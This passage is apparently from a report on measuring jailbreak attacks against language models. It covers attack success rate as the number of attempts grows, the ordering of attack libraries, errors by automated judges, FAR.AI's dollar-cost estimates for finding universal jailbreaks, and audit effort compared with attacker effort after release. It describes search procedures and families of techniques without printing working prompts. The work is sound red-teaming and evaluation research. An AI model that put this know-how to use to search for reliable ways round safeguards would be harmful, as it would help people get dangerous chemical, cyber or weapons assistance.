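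SABER also assumes that a Beta distribution fits the requests' success rates. The distribution passed the statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many requests had success rates near 0 or 1. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used a different method to fit a modified version of SABER to their results on SAGE. It gave an ASR@100 of 55% for Llama-3.1-8B, but they had measured 67%, so they drew no conclusions beyond 100 attempts. This wasn't a direct test of SABER, but it shows why an auditor should check that the fitted curve reproduces the existing data before extending it.

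Under a Beta distribution, ASR always approaches 100% as attempts increase, which is wrong if some requests never break. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a fraction $\pi$ of requests never break, so ASR levels off at $1-\pi$. But 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never breaks from one that breaks once in 10,000 attempts. If more than 5% of requests are unbreakable, no number of attempts will bring ASR to 95%.

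### When the budget reverses a ranking

Success rates grow at different speeds, so an attack that beats another at one budget may lose to it at a different budget. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) re-tested 11 attacks, giving each the same number of calls to the target model. One of them, TAP, uses an attacking model to grow a tree of candidate prompts and prune the unpromising branches. On 200 HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% after 5 calls per request, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N. After 100 calls per request, TAP had succeeded on 91.5% and best-of-N on 96.0%.

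The final gap is only nine requests, and He and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences. They found the same crossover, though, when they averaged over five models on another test set, JailbreakBench. TAP led at 5 calls, the two attacks tied at 30, and best-of-N led by 78.6% to 71.6% at 100. But the average hides large differences between models, as the HarmBench results at 100 calls show.

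| Target model | Best-of-N | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.0% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 85.0% |

Best-of-N's lead on average comes mostly from OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models. TAP was well ahead on GPT-4o and also led on three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6), where it averaged 35% success within 20 calls, compared with 7% for best-of-N. An auditor therefore can't pick the best attack for a new model from somebody else's ranking. Some attacks are strong at every budget, though. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it in another task, came first among the automated attacks on JailbreakBench at every budget He and colleagues list, from 1 call to 100.

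Some attacks call an attacking model as well as the target. To break 60% of the JailbreakBench requests on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed one call to the target and about 17 to its attacking model per request, while PAIR needed 13 and about 7. Someone worried about getting an account closed would prefer ReNeLLM, and someone short of compute might prefer PAIR.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a single score that gives less credit to a success the more queries it took. This is better than ignoring effort, but different curves of success against attempts can get the same score, so a report should include the whole curve where possible. Published figures are often based on different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses an attack that got 392 tries at each request, and says that comparing it with a one-try attack is like comparing two-year survival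 under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

The threat model may also call for a different measure of success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, which suits an attacker who needs dependable help. By that measure, the success rate falls as attempts increase. An attack that works 90% of the time has a 35% chance of working ten times in a row.

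### Spending a fixed audit budget

An auditor who can make only a few attempts per request has to choose which attacks to try first. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, turned 30 published attacks into programs that run on a common system. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses those programs to compare ways of ordering the attacks when the auditor may try only five on each of 100 requests.

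The simplest order puts the attacks with the best past success rates first. The researchers also had GPT-4o rank the attacks based on the request and a short description of each attack, and they used Thompson sampling to incorporate feedback from earlier requests in the same audit.

Thompson sampling keeps a Beta distribution for each attack, representing what the auditor currently believes about its success rate. Before each request, the program draws a random number from each distribution and tries the attacks in order, highest number first. It then updates the distributions of the attacks it used. An attack with a good record usually gets a high number. One with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high number too, which keeps the auditor from settling on one attack too early.

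The table gives the share of requests broken within five attempts on GPT-5.2, alone and behind a LlamaGuard filter.

| Information used to order the attacks | No added defence | LlamaGuard filter |
|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 77.0% | 19.0% |
| Past rates and GPT-4o's ranking | 79.0% | 28.0% |
| Past rates and Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 25.4% |
| Past rates, GPT-4o's ranking and feedback | 79.8% | 34.6% |

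Without the filter, past success rates were nearly enough to decide which attacks to try first. A random order broke only 19% of the requests, so knowing which attacks usually work helped a lot. The filter made those success rates out of date, as the attack with the best record fell out of the top ten and the one ranked seventh became the most effective. An auditor who kept the old order would have reported breaking 19% of the requests, when the same five attempts per request could have broken 34.6%.

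The improvement required extra computation. GPT-4o's ranking used about 11,800 tokens per request, compared with about 10,700 for the attacks on the filtered model, though the system could reuse about 90% of the ranking tokens from a cache. Thompson sampling needs no extra model calls. Even without past data, it succeeded on 64% of requests against the unfiltered model, so auditors can learn a lot from the results of a short audit of an unfamiliar system. "Five attempts" also understates the effort, because some attacks in the library revise their prompts several times in response to the target.

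An auditor who wants to forecast the curve, rather than find as many failures as possible, should spread the attempts across many requests. In a simulated audit with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ most precisely with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests, because adding requests gives more information about how requests vary than repeating the same ones.

### The rule of three

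Sometimes an audit finds no successes at all. This doesn't prove that $p$ is zero, but it does limit how large $p$ can plausibly be. If an auditor makes $n$ independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

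$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, an auditor who sees 300 failed attempts in a row can be 95% confident that the success rate per attempt, $p$, is below about 1%. If $p$ were higher, a run of failures that long would have less than a 5% chance of happening.

If $p$ is exactly at the limit of 1%, an attacker has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. The auditor's failures are therefore strong evidence of safety only against an attacker who makes far fewer attempts than the auditor did, and many attackers together may make far more.

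The auditor also has to be clear about what $p$ refers to. Suppose the library's auditor makes 10 attempts on each of 300 randomly chosen novels and gets no endings. If the chatbot behaves like model B, ten attempts on one novel reveal no more than one attempt does, so the auditor has only 300 independent results and the upper bound is 1% of novels. Treating all 3,000 attempts as independent would give 0.1%, which is too low. For any particular novel the auditor has only 10 attempts, so the upper bound on that novel's chance of failure is 26%.

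### Learning and repetition

The rule of three and SABER both assume that the chance of success on a given request stays the same from one attempt to the next. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, so the chance on attempt $j$ becomes $p_j$ and the overall chance of success is

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{N}(1-p_j).$$

Early failures are weak evidence about the later $p_j$. In the battles that Jain and colleagues ran, attackers with no memory of earlier rounds lost all 36 of theirs, so the rule of three puts their chance of winning a battle below about 8%. That bound was correct for attackers without memory, but applying it to attackers in general would have been badly wrong, because attackers with memory won about a third of their battles. The developer of a hosted service can also respond to the attempts. If the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, for example, a forecast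 for 1,000 attempts may be too high for an attacker with one account.

Attempts can also be less independent than they look. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found this in their own experiment, where they used the same disguised prompt every time and set the target's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Each set of 100 attempts was in effect one attempt repeated 100 times, though every stored response looked normal. They raised the temperature and reran everything. They now recommend dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts, which should give a figure close to 1. A low figure is only a warning, because a filter that always returns the same refusal also produces one.

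The temperature setting can greatly change an audit's result. With SAGE protecting Llama-3.1-8B and 100 attempts per request, attacks succeeded on 59 of 100 requests at a temperature of 1 and on 16 at zero. Without a defence, the figures were 96 and 83. Temperature matters more with SAGE because the model judges the request as part of its randomly generated answer, so each new attempt gives the attacker another chance at a favourable judgement.

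A separate filter usually classifies the same text the same way each time, so an attacker has to vary the prompt. In another test on Llama-3.1-8B, the disguised prompt got past LlamaGuard-3 in 13.2% of attempts, but for only 14 requests. Randomly misspelled versions got past it in 2.6% of attempts but for 53 requests, although only 16 of those led to a harmful answer. An auditor who looked only at the percentage of successful attempts would have judged the misspelled prompts less effective at getting past the filter.

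### Mistakes by automated judges

People can't read a million responses, so another model is usually used to classify which attempts succeeded. Its false positives add up over repeated attempts in the same way as real successes. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe model will appear broken on 63% of requests after 100 attempts each, the same rate as model A. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which best-of-N looked like the strongest attack tested but became the weakest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives.

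If the judge recognises only a fraction $s$ of real successes, the rule-of-three bound rises from $3/n$ to about $3/(sn)$. With a judge that misses half of them, 300 apparent failures give a bound of 2% instead of 1%. Some judges may miss far more than half when an answer contains misleading text. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports tests on 596 human-labelled responses. Adding harmless framing around a harmful answer changed the verdicts of general-purpose models between 57% and 100% of the time. A classifier built for the task changed its verdict at most 6.7% of the time, but a gradient attack designed to fool it succeeded on 21 of 30 answers.

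The choice of judge affects forecasts too. When Feng and colleagues ran best-of-N on Llama-3.1-8B, they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.81 with one judge and 0.54 with the other. Budget@τ therefore depends on the judge as well as the attack and the target. *ATTCK-R* (2026) also acknowledges that a judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misreads one conversation may misread others like it. If an adaptive attacker uses the verdicts to plan its next message, an early mistake can misdirect the rest of the attack.

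Even when an attack is correctly judged a success, the attacker may not have got anything useful. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had a model grade the successes against SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B by how specific they were. The attack had succeeded on 67 of the 100 requests, but only 24 of those 67 produced specific, usable instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends that researchers check a sample of verdicts against human labels and report both false alarms and misses. For an audit that found nothing, the misses matter most, so the sample has to include answers known to be harmful.

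## What it costs to find a reusable jailbreak

Budget@τ measures how many attempts an attack needs on each request. Someone who wants help throughout a long project has a harder search, because they need one method that works on almost everything they ask, and most methods they try will fail. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated the dollar cost of finding such a method for four commercial models, using their 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

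### The search

The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 contain the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document. Another 21 add something to the request, such as a false claim of authority. A further 17 change its form, for example by encoding the text, and the remaining 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The team rewrote the techniques instead of copying them, because developers often block the exact wording of well-known prompts.

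These techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. FAR.AI tested 1,500 of them. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500, favouring techniques that tend to work.

The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of them state a harmful purpose. The other half, which outside experts reviewed, ask for specific technical information that has little legitimate use. This second half matters because an attacker can easily leave out a stated purpose, but rewording a request for this information doesn't make it harmless.

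Testing every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so the team used a three-stage filter, applied separately to each model and domain:

1. Try the combination on 8 requests, and keep it if it works on at least 4.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and keep it if it works on at least 12.
3. Try it on all 72 requests, and call it universal if it works on at least 54.

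The first stage filters out most of the failures using few resources, and it rarely rejects a good attack. A combination that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing.

### What the search found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
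| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage because the expert set was half the size of the random one. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, it was 46% compared with 1.8%. An attacker with the same experience would probably need only one or two tries on Grok, even though the expert had not tailored the combinations to any model.

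The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten model-domain pairs (Grok and Gemini, each in five domains). An auditor could therefore use a cheap random search to decide where an expert should spend time, at least on models this weak.

Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, suggests two reasons in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* He says that developers started with biology, so those safeguards have had longer to improve, and that dangerous biology is easier to separate from ordinary science than dangerous chemistry is. The difference between Grok versions fits the first explanation. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was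 no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

The two models that held up did so in different ways. When the team sent the requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked all of them before Fable 5 wrote anything. OpenAI's service blocked more than 80% of the biology and cyber requests at that point but few of the chemistry and explosives requests, which GPT-5.6 Sol itself almost always refused.

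All 360 requests were harmful, so the test could not measure how often these safeguards block legitimate users. A developer could get a perfect score by refusing all discussion of chemistry. Gleave recalled asking Fable 5 how sake is fermented and being passed to another model because the system treated the question as biology.

### How the judge's mistakes affect the counts

GPT-5.4-mini graded each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three tests to count as a jailbreak. Five FAR.AI red-teamers then labelled 600 answers by hand. After rechecking the disagreements, they found that GPT-5.4-mini had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

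A combination counts only if it succeeds at least 75% of the time, so jailbreaks that the judge misses can lower the count. Of the 600 answers, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge had marked 206 of those 400 as failures, but 58 of the 206 (28%) were real jailbreaks. If that share holds more widely, a combination that the judge scores at 70% may work more than 75% of the time. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

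The biology results need the most caution. Half of the 40 biology answers that the judge marked as failures were real jailbreaks, so some universal jailbreaks for biology may have gone uncounted. But both companies' services blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model answered, so the safeguards for biology do seem stronger.

Misses are less likely to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. The red-teamers found no real jailbreaks in 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, although both models are older than those in the table.

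### Average cost and the cost of a first success

The team calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The totals were therefore about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But an attacker can stop at the first jailbreak instead of finding 63, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first.

Their imagined attacker takes combinations in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If it works on fewer than 4, the attacker drops it. Otherwise the attacker runs a longer test, for a total of 103 attempts, to make sure that the combination is reliable. The search ends when one passes. Its expected cost is

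$$\text{cost} = c \times \left[8 + s\,(103-8)\right] \times \frac{V}{W} \times r.$$

Here $c$ is the average price of an attempt. The bracket gives the average number of attempts per combination, where $s$ is the average chance that a combination survives the first 8 attempts. $V$ is the number of combinations in the pool, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests, so $V/W$ is the number the attacker must try before one passes. The last factor, $r$, corrects for near-duplicates.

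Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and the pool has 1,000 combinations, of which 50 pass the first test and 20 pass both. On average, the attacker makes $8 + 0.05 \times 95 = 12.75$ attempts per combination and tries 50 combinations to find one that passes both, which costs about $64 before the correction. Without the short first test, the attacker would make 103 attempts on each of those 50 combinations and spend $515.

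### Why 103 attempts?

Eight attempts are too few to show that a jailbreak is reliable, since one that works only half the time has a 14% chance of working on at least 6 of 8 requests. Timm and colleagues chose the length of the longer test so that a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% would pass no more than 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% would pass at least 80% of the time.

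With $K$ attempts and a true rate $p$, the measured rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. Under the usual normal approximation, the first limit puts the pass mark 1.645 standard deviations above 75%, and the second puts it 0.842 standard deviations below 85%. These two distances have to fit into the gap of 10 percentage points:

$$\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} + 0.842\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}}{\sqrt{K}} = 0.10.$$

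The top of the fraction comes to 1.013, so $\sqrt{K}$ is 10.13 and $K$ is 102.6, which rounds up to 103.

The 103 attempts are enough for the test that Timm and colleagues describe, which needs a pass mark of 85 successes to meet both limits. The cost formula uses a looser pass mark of 78, which is 75% of 103 rounded up. A jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% would reach that mark nearly half the time. The formula also marks down weaker combinations before applying the test, but this lowers the chance only to a little over a third, still far above 5%.

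The search modeled in the formula also differs from the one FAR.AI ran, which had only 72 requests per domain. These estimates are for a hypothetical attacker and don't record what anyone actually spent.

### The estimates by domain

The table gives the estimated cost of a first universal jailbreak, with and without the short test.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with short test | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with short test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
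|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found | None found |

These figures are easy to confuse with the averages. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber domain, but the table has $206. The $24 is the cost of the search divided by the number of cyber jailbreaks it found, while the $206 is the cost for an attacker who needs just one and has to confirm that it works. The announcement also wrongly describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. The $58 average counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the search found none for biology on Grok.

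The correction for near-duplicates also raises the estimates in this table. To calculate it, Timm and colleagues compare the techniques in each pair of successful combinations, leaving out any technique that every combination uses. If two combinations have four techniques each and share three, they use five different techniques in all, and their overlap $\rho$ is 3/5, or 60%. For $n$ equally good combinations that all overlap by the same amount,

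$$r = 1 + (n-1)\rho.$$

With ten successes and a 60% overlap, $r$ is 6.4, so the estimated cost is 6.4 times what it would be with no overlap.

There is no obvious reason why this attacker would need more attempts. If 10 of 1,000 combinations work, someone who draws them at random will find the first after about 91 draws on average, whether or not the ten resemble each other. The correction therefore probably overstates the effort needed for a first success. The similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten with one fix.

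Timm and colleagues varied the settings and found that the models stayed in the same order but the dollar amounts changed a lot, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than as prices. For example, if the longer test has to distinguish 75% from 80% instead of from 85%, it needs 441 attempts instead of 103, and the cost rises roughly in proportion. Oddly, raising the threshold for "universal" lowers the estimated cost, partly because the confirmation test then needs fewer attempts.

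### The size of the test limits the claim

For models with no universal jailbreaks, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead set $W$ to about 3, following the rule of three, and report a cost of more than $14,200. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average.

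If an auditor tests $N$ combinations at a cost of $k$ dollars each and they all fail, the lower bound on the attacker's average cost is

$$\frac{k}{3/N} = \frac{Nk}{3}.$$

Testing all the combinations costs $Nk$, so the bound is at most a third of what the auditor's search would cost at the attacker's prices. To show this way that a jailbreak costs at least $1 million to find, an auditor would need to run a $3 million search and find nothing.

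The figure therefore depends on the size of the test as well as the safeguards. For the same model, the bound would have been $1,420 with 100 failed combinations instead of 1,000, and $142,000 with 10,000.

Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much if a universal jailbreak exists. That is too strong, because the bound is on the average cost. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations work, about a quarter of attackers will find one within their first 100 tries, for around $4,300. The bound also covers only random combinations of these 67 techniques, so an attacker with a different method might pay much less.

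Timm and colleagues' calculation of the figure also has a problem. They give the same $14,200 for all 12 combinations of model and domain with no universal jailbreak, although the models have different prices. The figure is also the same with and without the short test, which suggests that it includes the cost of nearly all 103 attempts on every combination. An attacker who dropped almost every combination after 8 attempts would spend about a thirteenth as much, lowering the bound to roughly $1,100.

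FAR.AI's claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" depends on using the higher bound of $14,200, which is 139 times the cost of the cheapest first success on Grok and 24 times that of the most expensive one on Gemini. With the lower bound of $1,100, those ratios fall to about 11 and 2. Whichever bound is used, the success counts are strong evidence that the other two models resisted this search much better. There were 448 successes on Grok, 249 on Gemini, and none on the other two.

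### The Minimal Standard and adaptive attacks

FAR.AI used the same techniques to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires a model to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks can reliably get usable help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including input and output filters and monitoring of the model's reasoning or activations. They argue that a developer who fails the standard has left out protections that competitors already use, but they don't treat passing as proof of security.

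The standard covers only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running an adaptive search for every combination and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks work especially well against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The $14,200 figure describes two of those models, so it is less informative than a figure for less robust models would be.

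Five days after FAR.AI launched the leaderboard, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The leaderboard's zero doesn't rule out such jailbreaks. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out that labour, which could easily cost more than the computing.

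A ranking based on fixed prompts may also not hold for attackers who adapt. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 closed models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate rose from about 18% with single messages to 73% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate with single messages but the lowest of all, about 8%, in conversations. Cisco did not use FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak, so its figures aren't comparable with FAR.AI's.

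### Other costs the estimate leaves out

The estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker without it would have to collect the techniques, write software to combine them and build a judge to grade the answers. Timm and colleagues therefore present the dollar figures as a measure of relative difficulty for such attackers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that the figures aren't market prices for jailbreaks.

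The price of an attempt also excludes the risk of losing an account. An attacker who tries 333 combinations on 8 requests each sends more than 2,600 harmful requests, which a developer may notice. OpenAI looks for patterns of misuse across accounts, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026). If a new account costs $d$ dollars and the developer closes it after $k$ requests, each attempt costs an extra $d/k$ dollars. A $20 account that lasts 50 requests adds 40 cents, which would make a 10-cent attempt five times as expensive.

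Gleave thinks account bans are currently weak because resellers make it easy to get around them. He says everyone he knows in China has a Claude account, even though Anthropic blocks accounts from there. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would raise $d$ without making users prove who they are.

Finally, nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The judge looked for specific and relevant content, and the red-teamers who reviewed its judgments were not experts in chemistry or biology. A wrong answer might be useless to an attacker, and a novice couldn't tell that it was wrong. Gleave described conflicting research on whether jailbreaking makes a model less accurate. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that accuracy fell by up to 92% when they jailbroke a model trained to refuse mathematics questions, while a more recent study from Anthropic found almost no loss in newer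 models. Gleave concluded that developers shouldn't count on jailbroken models giving bad answers.

### Responses from developers and newer tests

FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is a fair objection to treating all 249 jailbreaks as equally serious, but each one got detailed answers to most of the requests in at least one dangerous domain. Anthropic's spokesperson Michael Aciman credited the company's continued investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond to a request for comment.

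Developers also disagree about which jailbreaks need fixing. Gleave said that one developer may treat a universal jailbreak as a top priority while another replies that fixing a similar one isn't on its roadmap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Gleave is not neutral, since FAR.AI also tests models for developers before release.

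The first version of the leaderboard includes no open-weight models because FAR.AI was still working out a fair standard for them. Gleave said that his team had tested every leading open-weight release and had never needed more than a few hours to break one. In November 2026, FAR.AI published a separate test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers started its answer with one short, fixed piece of text. An attacker who already knows that text does not need to search for a jailbreak.

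Newer versions have replaced several of the models that FAR.AI tested in July. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan launched a tracker in December 2026 that covers some of the newer versions, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Two Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding less than 3% of the time within 15 attacks. That doesn't show whether Google has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found, because prompt injection is a different kind of attack. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken when an attacker persists. FAR.AI could not test this because it used fixed prompts.

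## Audit budgets against attacker effort after release

An audit ends on a fixed date, while attackers can keep working on a model for as long as it is available. The effort asymmetry is the difference between the effort that goes into an audit and the total effort attackers can make after release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private teams began attacking the model's safeguards on 3 June, and the company released the model on 9 July. The teams therefore had 36 days, much longer than the week outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If GPT-5.6 stays available for a year, attackers will have about ten times as long as those teams did.

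### Where the asymmetry comes from

The number of people matters as much as the number of days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Almost none of them want to attack it, but if one in 100,000 did, 200 million users would include 2,000 attackers, about four times the number of participants in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran.

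Attackers can also share what they find. An expert may need days to find a jailbreak that others can then copy in minutes. For example, if one reader learns to get endings from the library's chatbot by asking for the recap of a sequel, and posts the trick on a forum, every other reader can use it.

Meanwhile, attackers' methods improve, so a model that passes an audit in January will face newer methods by December. Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the job of attacking models, says that whenever developers have made progress, his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks.

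Auditors have better access than outside attackers. The teams testing GPT-5.6 could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and immediately see how the filters had labelled each message. In earlier joint work on biology safeguards, OpenAI switched off some of its protections and enforcement so that UK AISI could attack one component at a time. An ordinary attacker has to guess why a message failed and may lose an account for sending it. An hour of auditing is therefore probably worth several hours of outside attack, though it's hard to say how many.

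### Ten thousand failures, then ten million attempts

Suppose an auditor makes 10,000 independent attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 3/10,000, or 0.03%. After release, 2,000 attackers each make 50 attempts a day for 100 days, which comes to 10 million attempts. At a success rate of 0.03%, they would have

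$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0003 = 3{,}000$$

successes. In general, after $n$ failures in the audit, the expected number of successes in $M$ later attempts could be as high as $3M/n$. To get that number down to one, the auditor would need 30 million failed attempts.

The 3,000 is a limit and not a forecast. Much lower success rates fit the audit's result even better, as the table shows.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that all 10,000 audit attempts fail | Expected successes in 10 million later attempts |
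|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 5% | 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 90% | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 99% | 10 |
| 0.00001% | 99.9% | 1 |

An auditor whose 10,000 attempts all failed can't tell the last three rows apart, but a developer would care a great deal whether to expect 100 successes or one.

The calculation assumes that the audit's attempts were independent, which they rarely are. If the auditor only repeated 100 techniques, each of which always works or never works, up to 3% of similar techniques could still work.

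It also assumes that later attackers resemble the auditor. Most will be less skilled, so the average attempt after release is probably less likely to succeed than the average attempt in the audit. But a few may be experts with months to spend on methods that the auditor never tried, which the 0.03% limit does not cover.

Sharing is a bigger problem for the calculation because once somebody publishes a reusable jailbreak, the people who copy it succeed nearly every time, and the number of successes depends on how many people copy it. The time until the first discovery then matters more than the total. At a success rate of 0.03%, the first success takes about 3,300 attempts on average. The 2,000 attackers together make 100,000 attempts a day, so they would need 48 minutes. At a success rate of one in a million, they would need ten days.

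Finally, not every success leads to harm. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the attacker's cost grows exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. This is true only if a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. Suppose an attack takes 50 exchanges and each attempt at an exchange gets past the safeguards with probability $p = 0.9$. An attacker who can simply retry a blocked exchange needs about 56 attempts in all. One who has to start again after every block needs

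$$\frac{p^{-50}-1}{1-p} \approx 1{,}900.$$

OpenAI's argument therefore depends on what the company does when it blocks a message. If it closes the account and the attacker loses the work so far, the effort required grows exponentially with the number of exchanges. If the attacker can reword the message and carry on, the effort grows only in proportion to that number.

### What audits spend and find

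UK AISI has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information roughly as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

UK AISI also compared two systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The increase is real progress, but the two times measure different work, because the expert used an already public attack on the first system and had to invent one for the second. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. If someone published the new attack, however, anyone able to copy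 it, including a novice, might again need only minutes.

Davies calls the time to a jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". His team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. The time also varies between developers, from around 30 minutes to around 5 hours for recent models. Since the team gets better with practice, 7 hours of its time in 2025 probably indicates stronger safeguards than 7 hours would have in 2023.

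UK AISI found little sign that models become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more capable. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. The institute attributes most of the improvement in resistance to the work developers put into safeguards, so an auditor can't assume that the successor to a robust model is robust.

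The institute's later tests focused on cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The released system therefore differed from the one the institute had broken, and nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that the fixes worked.

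OpenAI spent far more on its next models. The table combines the GPT-5.6 card with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Who searched | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's automated search | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Best universal jailbreak solved 10% of test tasks, and 0% after repairs |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private teams | More than a month | Weaknesses that OpenAI mitigated before launch |
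| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | Several rounds | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
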